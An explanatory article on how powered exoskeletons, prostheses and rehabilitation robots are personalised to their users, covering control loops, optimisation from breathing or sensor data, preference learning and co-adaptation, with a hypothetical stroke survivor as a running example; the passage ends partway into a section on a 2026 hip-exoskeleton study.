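# How exoskeletons, prostheses and rehabilitation robots should defer to their user's body and preferences

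## What are these devices, and what would deferring to a user mean?

Powered exoskeletons, prosthetic limbs and rehabilitation robots are machines that move, or help to move, part of a human body. Their users include people who have had a stroke or a spinal cord injury, lost a limb, or grown weak with age or illness. Traditionally, an engineer decided how such a machine would behave and a clinician adjusted it by hand. Machine-learning software now does part of that work by estimating how the wearer is moving and adjusting the help to match, in some research devices several times a minute.

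Such a device defers to its user when the user's body, intention, preferences and decisions determine what it does, within stated limits. Deference here describes how people have built and set up the device, not an attitude the device has towards its wearer.

### Three kinds of device

An exoskeleton runs alongside a limb, while a prosthesis replaces the missing part of a limb and extends from what remains. In *Control strategies for active lower extremity prosthetics and orthotics*, Tucker, Olivier and colleagues (2015) use "exoskeleton" only for devices that strengthen able-bodied people and call a device for an impaired limb an "orthosis", but later reviews mostly use "exoskeleton" for both.

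Some leg exoskeletons serve people who cannot move their legs at all. Kardoudi (2026), in *FDA-cleared exoskeleton puts spinal-cord patients back on their feet*, reports that the US Food and Drug Administration has authorised the sale of Eve, a personal exoskeleton from the French company Wandercraft. Eve keeps its own balance, so a person with a spinal cord injury can stand and walk indoors with both hands free. Baud, Manzoori and colleagues (2021), in *Review of control strategies for lower-limb exoskeletons to assist gait*, call such machines "full mobilization" exoskeletons. The motors supply all the torque (the turning force about a joint), and the software can treat the legs as passive.

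Partial-assistance exoskeletons are lighter and serve people who can already walk, for instance after a stroke. They are harder to get right because the wearer's muscles are also working, and the device has to help more than it hinders. In *Autonomous Powered Ankle Exoskeleton Improves Foot Clearance and Knee Hyperextension After Stroke*, Pruyn, Murray and colleagues (2024) tried one on a 23-year-old woman whose right side had been weak since a stroke fifteen years earlier. Their Utah Ankle Exoskeleton weighs about 1.5 kg and has a cuff around the shin and a plate under the insole of the shoe.

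Powered leg prostheses often switch among preset behaviours as they detect a change of task or a new phase of the step. In *Continuous volitional control of a bionic leg supports diverse walking patterns*, Damonte, Avanci Gaudio and colleagues (2026) instead gave continuous control of a motorised ankle to three men who had each lost a leg below the knee. Electrodes on the residual limb recorded electrical activity (electromyography, or EMG) from two muscles, one that used to point the foot and one that used to lift it. EMG signals vary over time and pick up interference from sources such as power lines, according to *Lower limb exoskeleton robot and its cooperative control*. Damonte and colleagues passed the signals through a computer model of muscle and tendon fitted to each man's intact leg, and the model's output set the ankle's torque. The men also had to learn to use the system, and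 after two days of training, an average of 87% of their peaks in muscle activity fell within the target timing.

Two of the three had undergone surgery that links opposing muscles in the residual limb, which preserves some feeling of their movement. A larger study of that surgery, *Continuous neural control of a bionic limb restores biomimetic gait after amputation*, found that seven people who had it reached a top walking speed 41% higher than that of a matched group without it. This comparison measures the effect of the surgery more than that of the software.

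Therapy robots often stand beside the patient. A well-known one, MIT-Manus, moves the arm in a plane. *Results of Clinicians Using a Therapeutic Robotic System* describes the exercise as repeated reaching toward an end point under impedance control, which makes the robot act like a spring, pulling harder the further the hand strays. Rodgers, Bosomworth and colleagues (2019) tested it with 770 stroke patients in *Robot assisted training for the upper limb after stroke (RATULS)*. After three months, 44% of the robot group met the trial's threshold for better arm function, compared with 42% of those given usual care and 50% of those who practised everyday tasks with a therapist for the same number of hours. None of these differences was statistically significant.

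A therapist uses a rehabilitation robot so that the patient can eventually do without it, which complicates deferring to the patient. In *AI in therapeutic and assistive exoskeletons and exosuits*, van der Kooij, van Asseldonk and colleagues (2025) say that a therapeutic exoskeleton should give only as much support as the patient needs. That may well be less than the patient would like.

### From sensor to motor

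All of these machines run a loop many times a second. Sensors measure the body and the device, software estimates what the user is doing and uses that estimate to choose a torque or a position, and a motor controller delivers it. Tucker and colleagues call estimating, choosing and delivering the high, middle and low levels of control, and they put safety mechanisms underneath every level.

The Utah exoskeleton makes a convenient example. One sensor reads the angle of the ankle and another, on the shin, reads how the lower leg is tilting and turning. The software then has to work out where the wearer is in the gait cycle, the interval from one strike of the heel to the next strike of the same heel. If the two strikes happen at times t₁ and t₂, then at any moment t in between

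phase = (t − t₁) / (t₂ − t₁),

which runs from 0 to 1, or from 0% to 100% of the cycle. Anyone with a recording can compute this exactly. A device in use cannot, because t₂ has not happened yet. It has to estimate the phase, and the Utah device does so with a software rhythm that locks on to the wearer's steps.

Next comes the torque. Pruyn and colleagues add two parts together, a spring-like pull towards a neutral ankle angle and a push late in the stance, when the foot is about to leave the ground. In symbols,

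torque = k(θ₀ − θ) − bω + push(phase),

where θ is the ankle angle, θ₀ the neutral angle, ω the speed at which the ankle is turning, k the stiffness and b the damping. The pattern of torque that results over one stride is an assistance profile, and a handful of adjustable numbers describes it. In this study the experimenters chose the numbers by hand, from the woman's comments and their own experience. The low-level controller then compares the torque it has asked for with the torque it infers from the bend in a spring, and corrects the difference.

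The torque can be modest. The device can deliver 40 newton-metres, but at push-off it gave her a peak of about 9 newton-metres, or 0.14 per kilogram of body weight, which was 14% of the total torque at her ankle.

This loop does not determine which profile is good. Much research on healthy walkers has judged profiles by metabolic cost, the energy a person uses for a movement, usually estimated from breathing. Pruyn and colleagues looked at the movement itself and found that the woman's foot cleared the ground by an extra 3.1 to 5.4 cm with the exoskeleton, depending on speed and slope. This matters because low clearance is associated with falls.

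### The trouble with an average user

An ankle exoskeleton that uses the average of the best settings for a few dozen healthy volunteers can cause trouble for other users simply because their bodies are shaped differently. *Embodied Lower-limb Exoskeleton Assistance* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) surveys research mostly on healthy adults, and even they differ clearly from one another. The knee rolls and slides as it bends, and joints vary in shape, so a hinge with a fixed axis can press on the skin and load the joint. In one study of a soft suit, no anchor-point position was best for every participant. In another, the straps and the flesh beneath them absorbed about 55% of the device's work as the load came on and returned most of it later, so the help reached the ankle late.

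Disabled users also vary in ways that healthy volunteers do not. A stroke can weaken one leg, dull the sense of where the foot is, and cause spasticity, in which abnormal reflexes tighten a muscle against the person's will. People then develop their own ways of walking. Tucker and colleagues observe that a limp may be the optimal outcome for a given condition, so a controller has to handle walking patterns far from the typical gait.

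A model of the average walker can fail badly on stroke survivors. In *Two-Stage Personalized Gait Phase Estimation in Stroke Survivors During Exoskeleton-Assisted Walking*, Ryu and Hur (2026) trained three kinds of neural network on healthy people to estimate gait phase from a single thigh sensor. They then ran the networks on recordings of five stroke survivors walking in a powered knee exoskeleton. The worst network had a typical error of 22% of the gait cycle, or about a third of a second in a 1.45-second stride. Random guessing would give an error of about 29%. The best network had an error of 7%. After calibration on four to seven of the person's own strides, all three networks had errors below 4%.

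Stroke may not explain all of that gap, because the five stroke survivors also wore an exoskeleton, unlike the healthy walkers, and a different sensor. All five were men, and they were fairly able, since they could all walk without a cane.

Training on data from stroke survivors instead should help, but software fitted to a group of them may still fit an individual poorly. Van der Kooij and colleagues describe a study of reaching and grasping in ten people after stroke, in which software fitted to the individual recognised up to 96% of movements and software fitted to several users at once recognised 83%. Patient data are also scarce. *Towards Data-Driven Adaptive Exoskeleton Assistance for Post-stroke Gait* (2025) uses data from four people walking on a treadmill. *Continual Online Personalization of Exoskeleton Control via Gait Feature-Aware Experience Replay* (Song and Kang, 2026) is also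 aimed at stroke survivors, but its participants were able-bodied people imitating a one-sided weakness.

### Whose objective?

Even with better data about bodies, sensors on the leg could not show which outcome the wearer cares about most. In Harvard SEAS's *Can AI Make Wearable Technologies and Assistive Devices More Helpful?* (2026), Patrick Slade, who develops wearable robots at Harvard, lists several outcomes that a designer might tune for: lower energy use, higher speed, more even steps, and less load on a painful knee.

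This is why personalisation is what AI researchers call an alignment problem, the problem of getting a machine to act on what people want rather than on a convenient substitute. Here the objective is what one user wants, which she has only partly put into words and may later revise. The machine is attached to her body, so if it is wrong about what she wants, it can push or pull her in ways she doesn't want.

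Van der Kooij and colleagues conclude that full autonomy, with no human operator in the loop, is neither necessary nor desirable for an exoskeleton. For assistive devices, they prefer that the machine generate strategies and a human select or approve them, ideally without delay and at a subconscious level. Subconscious approval makes sense when someone is stepping off a kerb, but it is a strange way to decide whether the device may start behaving differently from now on, since users who don't notice giving approval have hardly given it. The right kind of approval depends on what exactly the device is supposed to defer to.

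### Five things to defer to

Ruth, a hypothetical woman much like the one in the Utah study, has a weak right leg and a powered ankle exoskeleton that she takes home. How the device behaves should depend on her body, what she intends at the moment, her lasting preferences, her command to stop, and her decisions about how the device may change.

The device has to suit Ruth's body even before she expresses a preference. Its timing should be based on her strides, and its stiffness should be one her knee can tolerate. The Utah study shows that this can go wrong even with a person at the controls. Early in stance, the woman's knee bend increased from 7° to 20°, close to the normal pattern, but later in stance her knee straightened more than it had without the device. Pruyn and colleagues think the spring-like support was probably too stiff, though they had tuned it with her feedback.

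A device can defer to its user's body without copying what that body does now. Some controllers estimate the torque the wearer's joints are producing and add a fraction of it. Van der Kooij and colleagues leave open whether this would improve an impaired gait or amplify its faults. Ruth's limp is evidence about what her leg can do, but it may also be what she bought the device to change.

The wearer's intention can change within seconds or less, as when she slows down for a child or turns towards a chair. Baud and colleagues regard recognising her intention as the main challenge in assisting gait, since the device has no direct communication with her. A button is predictable and rarely misread, and it works well enough for choosing between level ground and stairs, where changes usually come at least several seconds apart. But pressing it takes attention and a free hand, which she may not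 have if she is holding crutches. Nobody can press a button for every push of the ankle, so within a stride the device must estimate what she intends.

Preferences last longer. Ruth may like a gentler push than the one that saves her most energy, because it feels steadier or makes the motor less noticeable. She could turn a dial herself, or software could infer what she likes from how she reacts to different settings. Her preferences may still change. In a study of ankle exoskeletons that van der Kooij and colleagues cite, people could tune their own assistance reliably, but their choices depended on how fast they were walking, how long they had used the device and whether they had a technical background.

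Software should treat a command to stop differently from a preference, even a strong one. It may reasonably average Ruth's preferences, or discount one that looks like a slip, but it should not weigh "stop" against her earlier choices. An override is any action by which she stops, resists or replaces what the device is doing. Designers must also decide how the device should stop, because cutting the power mid-stride could make her fall. This requires a safety envelope, a set of limits on position, speed, force and rate of change that hold regardless of the learned settings.

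Finally, adaptation means any lasting change in how the device behaves, whether the algorithm, Ruth, a clinician or the maker makes it. Ruth cannot approve every such change. Song and Kang's controller revises part of its neural network at every third heel strike, and when Ryu and Hur replayed one man's recorded walking, their software updated itself 83 times in 88 strides. But she can decide which settings may change and by how much, who else may change them, and whether she can restore the old ones. She would need to know what the changes might make worse. In Song and Kang's experiment, a version that learned only from the latest strides lost accuracy on speeds and slopes it had handled before. If Ruth agreed to a device that learns to help her uphill, it could become worse at helping her on level ground.

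## How does a device fit itself to one body?

Software can change when Ruth's exoskeleton pushes and how hard, but it cannot move a hinge or tighten a strap. Fitting a device to one body therefore starts with the frame, and the software has to work around any misfit that remains.

### Fitting the frame

The mismatch between a fixed hinge and a rolling, sliding knee grows as the knee bends, according to a calculation that Liu and colleagues cite. One joint design uses gears to copy the rolling and sliding, and it cut misalignment by about 70% compared with a single-axis hinge. But the gears fix the ratio of rolling to sliding, and the right ratio differs from person to person. Engineers can also use medical images of one person's knee to shape a four-bar linkage that follows its path, but the linkage fits only that person and doesn't adapt if their knee changes.

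A self-aligning mechanism removes the need to guess where the joint's axis is. Extra joints without motors slide and swivel freely beside the powered one, so the useful turning force reaches the leg without most of the stray forces. One such mechanism can follow many different knees, but every added joint makes the device more complicated. Frame length also matters. In one experiment, with the same error at the knee axis, a robot thigh that was too short changed the forces on the leg more than one that was too long.

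Better alignment alone would not remove the delay caused by straps and flesh, because even a well-aligned frame has to push through them. Attachment points can also affect joints that the device does not assist. When researchers moved the anchors of a soft suit that assisted only the hip, the wearers' knees and ankles also moved differently.

The right settings are hard to calculate from someone's height and weight. A push that is well timed at the motor may reach the ankle late, and the delay depends on the wearer's calf and how tightly they fastened the strap that day. Trying some settings and measuring the results is often easier.

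### Tuning by trial

Human-in-the-loop optimization means changing a device's settings step by step while measuring how the wearer responds. For an ankle exoskeleton, four numbers can describe the assistance profile: the peak torque, when in the stride it occurs, and how long the torque takes to rise and to fall. Trying ten values of each would give 10,000 combinations, and testing each combination for two minutes would take the wearer about two weeks of nonstop walking.

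Researchers need a search method that requires far fewer trials, and many have used the covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy (CMA-ES), which works in rounds called generations. When the goal is to reduce metabolic cost, one generation goes like this.

1. The algorithm holds a current best guess, m, which is a list of the four numbers. It also holds a step size, σ, and a table, C, which records which numbers it should vary together and by how much.
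2. It draws eight settings at random around the guess. Each is x = m + σz, where z is a random list of four numbers whose spread follows C.
3. Ruth walks for two minutes with each setting while a mask measures her breathing. Two minutes is too short for her breathing to settle, so the software fits a curve to the readings and estimates where they would level off.
4. The algorithm ranks the eight settings from the least tiring to the most. Its new guess is a weighted average of the better ones, with the most weight on the best.
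5. It updates C and σ. If recent guesses have kept moving in the same direction, the steps get longer. If they have doubled back, the steps get shorter.

Eight settings at two minutes each make 16 minutes of walking per generation, not counting rests. Four generations take a little over an hour.

Breath measurements are noisy, and the walker changes as she tires or gets used to the device. Slade, Atkeson and colleagues (2024), in *On human-in-the-loop optimization of human–robot interaction*, explain that CMA-ES copes with both problems because it relies mainly on the ranking of the latest settings. The main alternative, Bayesian optimization, builds a statistical model of how good every possible setting is likely to be. This method can need very few measurements, but in its basic form the model gives Ruth's first clumsy minutes as much weight as her latest ones. Slade, Atkeson and colleagues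 think it is still unclear which method will work better on a new problem.

In *Comparing optimized exoskeleton assistance of the hip, knee, and ankle*, Franks, Bryan and colleagues (2021) used this method to tune 22 settings at once and cut the metabolic cost of walking by 50%. The four participants were healthy, and all were co-authors because each had to put in at least 50 hours. The comparison was with walking in the same 13.5 kg device while it applied no torque, so the result does not show that the device halves the effort of walking without it.

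Even in that study, the experimenters let the algorithm search for the lowest metabolic cost, measured with the breathing mask, only among settings that people could walk in comfortably. When they began assisting several joints together, the participants found the strongest ankle torques too much, and the experimenters lowered the limit from 1 to 0.8 newton-metres per kilogram of body weight.

### From a breathing mask to an ankle sensor

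Few people would want to wear a breathing mask in daily life. In *Personalizing exoskeleton assistance while walking in the real world*, Slade, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2022) looked for a way to do without one. They already had breath measurements and ankle sensor readings from ten people walking under about 3,600 exoskeleton settings. They used these data to train a simple statistical model to estimate which of two settings required less energy from the walker.

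For each setting, the model takes 64 numbers: the angle of the ankle at 30 points in the stride, its speed at the same 30 points, and the four torque settings. It subtracts one list from the other and computes

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−w·Δ)),

where Δ is the difference between the lists, w is a list of learned weights, and p is the probability that the first setting is the less tiring. The software compares every pair in a generation, adds up each setting's probabilities to get a score, and passes the ranking to CMA-ES. The rest of the algorithm stays the same.

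This works because the model only has to pick the better of two settings, which is easier than measuring how much energy someone is using. In the laboratory, each setting needed 30 seconds instead of two minutes, so eight generations took 32 minutes, a quarter of the time needed with a mask. For nine participants, the resulting settings were within 5% of those chosen using breath measurements.

Ten participants then walked outdoors in a portable version that weighed 1.2 kg per ankle. The device tuned itself over an hour of walking in short bouts on a public pavement, and it could evaluate a setting from 44 consecutive steps. Once it was tuned, participants chose to walk 9% faster than in ordinary shoes and used 17% less energy to cover the same distance. That was about twice the benefit of a generic profile that also adjusted to speed. But the generic profile came from treadmill tests, and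 Slade and colleagues say an average of the outdoor settings might have done better. Six of the ten said they would choose the exoskeleton over normal shoes for the same walk.

These conditions were favourable because every participant had already spent at least eight hours walking in powered ankle exoskeletons, and Slade and colleagues left people with mobility impairments to future work. The trained model also favours large, late torques and an ankle that is well extended as the toe leaves the ground, because these went with low energy use in the ten people whose data trained it. The study doesn't show whether the same movements would mean low effort in Ruth's weaker leg. To find out, someone would have to use the mask to measure energy use in people like her.

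Of the studies Liu and colleagues list from 2023 to 2026, some still aim to reduce the wearer's metabolic energy use, while others target lower muscle activity, combinations of bodily signals, or the wearer's stated preferences. Most tune two to six parameters, usually at a fixed speed and slope. Tuning a whole neural network this way is still not feasible because it has far more parameters than anyone could test while walking.

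### Skipping the tuning

Several newer methods aim to give a new wearer useful help with little or no tuning.

One way to fit an exoskeleton to its wearer is to estimate the torque that the wearer's own joints are producing and supply part of it. Researchers first record people with motion-capture cameras and force-sensing floors, calculate the torque at each joint, and train a neural network to estimate the same torque from sensors on the exoskeleton. Liu and colleagues report that these controllers typically supply 15% to 20% of the estimated torque after a short delay. One dataset for such controllers covers 28 activities, including running, jumping and squatting. The controllers are "task-agnostic", which means that nobody has to specify whether the wearer is on stairs or level ground.

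This fits the device to whatever the body is doing, which is mostly good for a healthy walker. But a device that adds a fraction of Ruth's own torque may strengthen her limp.

Another method does the trial and error in a computer simulation. A neural network learns to make a simulated person with more than 50 leg muscles walk, using reinforcement learning. In this kind of training, the software tries actions and adjusts itself to earn a higher score. The score typically rewards good balance, smoothness, low muscle effort and movement that resembles recorded human walking. A second network learns to control a simulated exoskeleton, either at the same time as the first or afterwards. During training the researchers randomly vary features of the simulation so that the controller will tolerate differences between the simulated person and a real one. They then load the controller on to the real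 device.

Tuning a device in simulation spares the wearer hours on a treadmill, but only if the simulated body is enough like the wearer's. In 2024, Slade, Atkeson and colleagues thought such models could not yet predict how people respond to most robotic devices, chiefly because the nervous system is so hard to simulate. Liu and colleagues also note that simulated muscle activation does not directly represent the energy a real person uses. To simulate Ruth, a programmer would need to know how weak each of her muscles is, how strong her spasticity is and how she compensates for both, and knowing all that would by itself make her device much easier to tune.

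In a third method, transfer, the designer trains a network on data from many people and then adapts it to a new user with a small amount of her data. In some versions her data need no labels, so she only has to walk for a while. The training then reduces both the network's errors on the earlier users and the difference between their sensor readings and hers. It can also give more weight to the earlier users who most resemble her. Transfer should work best when somebody in the dataset walks roughly as she does, which is more likely for a healthy thirty-year-old than for a stroke survivor.

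Few disabled people have been included in this research. Ryu and Hur calibrated their networks on stroke survivors, which provides some evidence that the networks transfer, but they used only recordings. The simulation-trained controllers in Liu and colleagues' survey are for healthy adults, but the survey's selection criteria left out nearly all studies of other people. Liu and colleagues also warn that a network can accurately predict a new person's movements without helping that person walk better.

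### When tuning doesn't help

The best direct test of human-in-the-loop optimization on disabled users in this literature had discouraging results. In *Shortcomings of human-in-the-loop optimization of an ankle-foot prosthesis emulator*, Welker, Voloshina and colleagues (2021) studied five people who had lost a leg below the knee or been born without part of one. Participants walked on a treadmill wearing a prosthetic foot driven by cables from nearby motors. The researchers used CMA-ES to tune five kinds of controller for low metabolic energy use, then compared each tuned setting with a generic one and with the person's own prosthesis.

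| Controller | Numbers tuned | Participant | Cost against generic setting | Cost against own prosthesis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heel stiffness | 2 | A | −3.5% | +11% |
| Imitation of muscle and tendon | 3 | B | +1.4% | +13% |
| Sideways balance | 2 | C | −1.2% | +7% |
| Sideways balance | 2 | D | +9.1% | +9% |
| Timed push | 5 | A | −3.0% | +16% |
| Timed push, fixed strength | 4 | A | +5.2% | −5% |
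| Timed push, fixed strength | 4 | E | +0.5% | +13% |
| Timed push, fixed strength, ten minutes per setting | 4 | B | +7.2% | +25% |

A minus sign means that the tuned setting took less energy. The tuned setting took less energy than the generic one in three of the eight runs, by at most 3.5%, and the breath measurement has an error of 2% to 3%. In seven of the eight runs, the person would have used less energy walking on their own prosthesis.

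In the run with five numbers, the algorithm settled on a push of almost zero, which left participant A with something close to a plain spring. Welker and colleagues then fixed the strength of the push at a much higher value so that the search could tune its timing, but the tuned setting was worse than the generic one. The near-zero push from the first search may therefore have been right for this man on that day.

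They also tried optimizing participant A's comfort. He walked with each setting for 23 seconds and said whether it was better or worse than the last. In a final comparison, he could ask for three settings in any order. He ranked the optimized setting last, calling it "too passive", and preferred the setting the search had started from, which he called "just right".

Repeatedly asking a user what he prefers can evidently leave a device at a setting he likes less than the one it started with. The evidence comes from one participant, so it doesn't show how often this happens. But a device that adapts to preferences should at least save its starting setting and offer it again at the end, which takes almost no extra effort.

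Welker and colleagues doubt that the controllers explain why a method that worked on healthy people in exoskeletons did so little here, since they tried five and some had lowered metabolic cost in earlier studies. Too little time per setting might be part of the reason, although the run with ten minutes per setting did no better. In each generation of that run, two of the three best settings were the same whether the researchers used the first two minutes or the last two.

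They think differences between exoskeleton and prosthesis users are a more likely explanation. Someone in an ankle exoskeleton can feel the push at her ankle and adjust to it, while someone with a prosthesis has to infer it from pressure in the socket and the movement of her knee and hip. The prosthesis user may also care more about not falling than about saving energy, and a run of odd settings could make her walk more cautiously throughout. These five people had also used prostheses for between 3 and 26 years, so they had had much longer to adapt to their own devices than to the one being tested.

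The study tested each controller on only one or two people, so it cannot show that the method fails for prostheses in general. Slade, Atkeson and colleagues, who include the senior author of Welker's study, list prosthetic legs among the devices with which the method has since reduced metabolic energy use.

Healthy people have also had disappointing results, so amputation cannot fully explain them. *Human-in-the-loop optimisation in robot-assisted gait training* (Christou, Sochopoulos and colleagues, 2025) applied CMA-ES to an assist-as-needed therapy controller, which helps only as much as the person's performance requires. Six healthy people tried to follow a set pattern of leg movement while the algorithm adjusted the stiffness of the exoskeleton's hip and knee, through 70 settings over two days. The algorithm appeared to converge on different stiffnesses for different people, but when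 participants tried their personal setting against a standard one, there was no measurable difference. Their performance did improve on the second day, with every setting.

### The body learns too

The second day helped because the participants had practised. People start to walk differently when they put on an exoskeleton, and their gait may keep changing for much longer than a typical experiment lasts.

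Poggensee and Collins, in *How adaptation, training, and customization contribute to benefits from exoskeleton assistance*, followed fifteen young, healthy adults who had never used one. After a day of initial tests, each trained for 72 minutes a day on five days with powered exoskeletons on both ankles. The researchers kept returning to the same generic profile, so that any change in its effect had to come from the walker. The metabolic cost fell along a curve of the form

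cost = a + a₀e^(−ωt),

where t is the time spent walking with assistance, a is the level at which the cost settles, a₀ is the extra cost at the start, and ω sets how fast that extra cost disappears. They counted a person as expert once the curve was within 5% of its final level. On average this took 109 minutes of walking.

In the group that did best, training supplied roughly half of the final energy saving and customization about a quarter. On the first day, the generic profile saved participants an average of 10% of the energy of walking with the exoskeleton switched off. After training, it saved the best group about 31%, and a personal profile raised that to 39%.

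How much the device varied its settings during training also mattered. Five people used only the generic profile and took about 218 minutes to become expert. Five others took 131 minutes with a device whose settings varied widely at first, then less as CMA-ES approached a good profile. For the last five, the search restarted every day, so the settings kept varying widely. They ended with a saving of only 17.5% from the generic profile and never became as skilled as the others. Some variation seems to help a person explore, but a device that keeps changing may prevent her from ever getting good at using it.

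The best settings also changed as people learned to use the device. The timing settled within a couple of generations, but the peak torque that minimized metabolic energy use was still rising after five days. Many participants disliked the assistance at first and thought it too strong, then grew more comfortable with it. If Ruth's clinician tuned her device on the first afternoon and locked it, she would still have a beginner's settings after she had learned to use it. But if the software gave her the strongest push an expert can use, she might hate it and stop using the device.

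The 109-minute figure is specific to that ankle device and those young adults. *Metabolic cost adaptations during training with a soft exosuit* describes people carrying a 20.4 kg load in a suit that assisted the hip. The suit reduced the energy they used to walk by 6.2% in the first session and by 10.5% in the third, after two sessions with 20 minutes of assisted walking each. The reduction then levelled off, and was still about 10% five months later. People with gait disorders may well need longer to adapt. *Activity-based training with the Myosuit*, a study of another soft suit, cites earlier evidence that a stroke can impair the ability to learn how a new force affects one's movements.

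Many studies still allow much less time. The usual warm-up lasts 5 to 30 minutes, according to *Learning to walk with a wearable robot in 880 simple steps*, and a 2026 experiment, *Effects of an actuated ankle exoskeleton on walking stability in healthy adults*, gave participants 10 minutes. Results from such short warm-ups mostly describe beginners. They can also make comparisons between two settings misleading, because people have had more practice by the time they try the second. In *The impact of gait pattern personalization*, a small study of a rigid walking robot, people found the last pattern they tried more comfortable than the first, but personalised patterns felt no better than standard ones.

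Learning to use less energy when walking with a device does not always mean learning to walk well. In therapy, a patient may learn to let the robot do the work. In a later study of trained users, *Lower limb biomechanics of fully trained exoskeleton users reveal complex mechanisms*, Poggensee and Collins (2024) found that when ankle assistance was strong, muscles at the unassisted joints worked harder. They call for longer studies to guard against overuse injuries. A user's whole-body energy use can fall even while one hip muscle is overworked.

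### Two learners at once

When the user and the software are both learning, each has to adapt to the other as the other changes. The problem is clearest in devices controlled by muscle signals (EMG). A program called a decoder turns these signals into movement of the device, and the user learns which contractions produce which movements.

Even when the decoder stays fixed, its design affects how well the user can learn. *User adaptation in Myoelectric Man-Machine Interfaces* (Hahne, Markovic and Farina, 2017) compared two types of decoder in ten able-bodied people and one person who had lost a hand. A classifier picks a movement from a short list, while a regression decoder turns muscle activity into continuous movement. The researchers disturbed the EMG signals, as sweat or a shifted electrode might. In offline analysis, where users could not react, the disturbance harmed both decoders about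 equally. When people used the decoders live and could adjust their muscle activity, it harmed the regression decoder less.

A likely reason is that small errors in a continuous movement show the user which way to correct. With a classifier, a slightly different contraction may change nothing, or may make the hand do something else entirely. Similarly, the review *Myoelectric control of robotic lower limb prostheses* says that users of prosthetic legs may not notice that the software has misread them and, if they do, can't tell which muscle to use differently. In *Effect of User Practice on Prosthetic Finger Control*, Krasoulis, Vijayakumar and Nazarpour (2019) studied ten able-bodied people and two who had lost a hand, and found that practice helps even with a decoder meant to feel natural.

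When the user and the decoder both learn, they can overcorrect for the same error. Suppose that a prosthetic hand closes at a speed equal to the user's muscle signal multiplied by a gain in the decoder. The user wants a speed of 1 and sends a signal of 1, but the gain is 0.8, so the hand closes too slowly. Next time she sends 1.25 to compensate, but the decoder has also raised the gain to 1, so the hand closes at 1.25, which is too fast. She then lowers her signal to 1 while the decoder cuts the gain back to 0.8, and the hand is too slow again. If only one of them had adjusted, the error would have disappeared in one step.

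Real users and decoders are more complicated, but the danger remains. Slade, Atkeson and colleagues warn that when a person and an optimizer have different goals and respond at similar speeds, the settings can oscillate, run away to extremes or settle on undesirable values. They mention treadmills that quickly enforced an unusual relation between walking speed and step rate, which led people to adopt strange but consistent ways of walking.

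The simple example also shows that the engineer who sets the decoder's learning speed partly decides whether the user or the software does most of the adjusting. The slower the decoder learns, the more the user has to adjust. *UW research team applies game theory to create a new framework* (Gillam, 2026) describes an attempt to predict how the two will adapt to each other. Amy Orsborn, Sam Burden and their colleagues at the University of Washington treat the user and the decoder as two players in a game who each keep adjusting their strategy. They tested the theory on people who steered a cursor with their forearm muscles while the decoder adapted. They could predict how changes to the algorithm would affect performance, and found that the interface's design could nudge people towards particular behaviour. Burden suggests that a therapist could use this to draw out muscle activity that is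 hard to teach by instruction. The same technique could also steer a user, perhaps without her ever knowing, towards muscle habits that are convenient for the software.

There is a theoretical case for keeping the decoder fixed. In *Encoder-Decoder Optimization for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, Merel, Pianto and colleagues (2015) showed that, under the assumptions of their model, a user and decoder that adapt together can do no better than a user who learns perfectly with the best possible fixed decoder. But someone has to find that decoder in advance, and because EMG signals vary over time, it may perform poorly a few months later. A reasonable compromise would be to update the decoder in small steps between sessions and keep it fixed while the user is practising.

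## How does a device learn what its user prefers?

Sensors can't measure whether Ruth likes the way her exoskeleton pushes, so she has to tell the device. She could turn dials until the push feels right, try two settings and pick the one she prefers, or rate each setting on a scale.

With dials, Ruth can go straight to the settings that interest her, and the software doesn't need a model of what she likes. But she has to work out how the dials affect one another, which gets harder with each added dial. With comparisons, the software chooses what she tries, and she only has to say which of two settings felt better. Each answer carries little information, though. An ankle exoskeleton that offers 25 peak torques and 31 timings has 775 combinations, and singling out one could take ten comparisons even if every question were ideal and every answer correct.

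Comparisons also can't show whether either setting is any good, since a user may prefer one setting to another even when both hurt. Ratings can show that both are unacceptable, and she can rate a setting without remembering the previous one. But if she rates a dozen settings "acceptable", the ratings don't show which she likes best, and her standards may shift as she gets used to the device.

### Early experiments

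*A Sample-Efficient Black-Box Optimizer* (Thatte, Duan and Geyer, 2017) proposed learning from preferences because it is hard to write down a numerical goal for a leg prosthesis or an exoskeleton. *Preference-Based Learning for Exoskeleton Gait Optimization* (Tucker, Novoseller and colleagues, 2019) tested an algorithm called CoSpar on three able-bodied people wearing Atalante, an exoskeleton from the company that makes Eve. Atalante moves the legs by itself, so the wearers' breathing did not show which gait they liked.

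CoSpar chose among 15 step lengths between 8 and 18 cm. After each trial, the wearer compared it with the previous one and could ask for a longer or shorter step. Each comparison covered only two trials because people had difficulty remembering more. After 20 trials, each person walked with three step lengths that the model had scored high, middling and low, without knowing which was which. All three people ranked them in the order the model predicted. In *Human Preference-Based Learning for High-dimensional Optimization of Exoskeleton Walking Gaits*, Tucker, Cheng and colleagues (2020) extended the method to many gait settings by searching along one line through the possibilities at a time.

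In *The role of user preference in the customized control of robotic exoskeletons*, Ingraham, Remy and Rouse (2022) gave 24 nondisabled people direct control of an ankle exoskeleton. Participants touched points on a blank grid, where one direction changed the peak torque and the other changed its timing. According to Exoskeleton Report's *Letting Exoskeleton Users Choose Their Own Settings, Dynamic Walking 2020* (2022), the researchers rearranged the grid for each trial so participants couldn't just return to the same spot.

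In the University of Michigan's *Exoskeletons with personalize-your-own settings*, participants settled on a setting in 105 seconds on average. Their preferred torques ranged from 7.9 to 19.4 newton-metres, while one person's choices typically varied by only 1.7 newton-metres from trial to trial. Preferred timing was less distinctive, varying by 1.5% of the gait cycle within a person and covering a range of only about 5% across the group. Height and weight had no effect on the preferred settings, so a clinician could not have used them to predict what each person would choose.

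In *User preference optimization for control of ankle exoskeletons*, Lee, Shetty and colleagues (2023) also used comparisons, with four settings and 13 people. A neural network ranked possible profiles, and each person repeatedly chose between their previous choice and a new suggestion. After fewer than 50 questions, people chose the resulting profile over a random one 88% of the time.

The network that ranked the exoskeleton's settings had already learned from earlier users' choices, according to University of Michigan's *Choosing exoskeleton settings like a Pandora radio station*. A new user therefore has fewer questions to answer if their tastes resemble those of earlier users. If their tastes differ, the network may rank the settings they would like so low that they never try them.

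### Four timings and a thumbstick

In *User preference-based human-in-the-loop tuning of exoskeleton assistance during walking*, Schäfer, Zhao and colleagues (2026) let people tune four settings directly, then measured how much metabolic energy they used walking with those settings. The 11 participants were healthy, averaged 23 years old and had never worn an exoskeleton. They walked on a treadmill in a hip exoskeleton that pushed each thigh backwards and then forwards during every stride. Its peak torque stayed at 12 newton-metres, about 17% of the peak torque the hip itself produces when driving the leg backwards.

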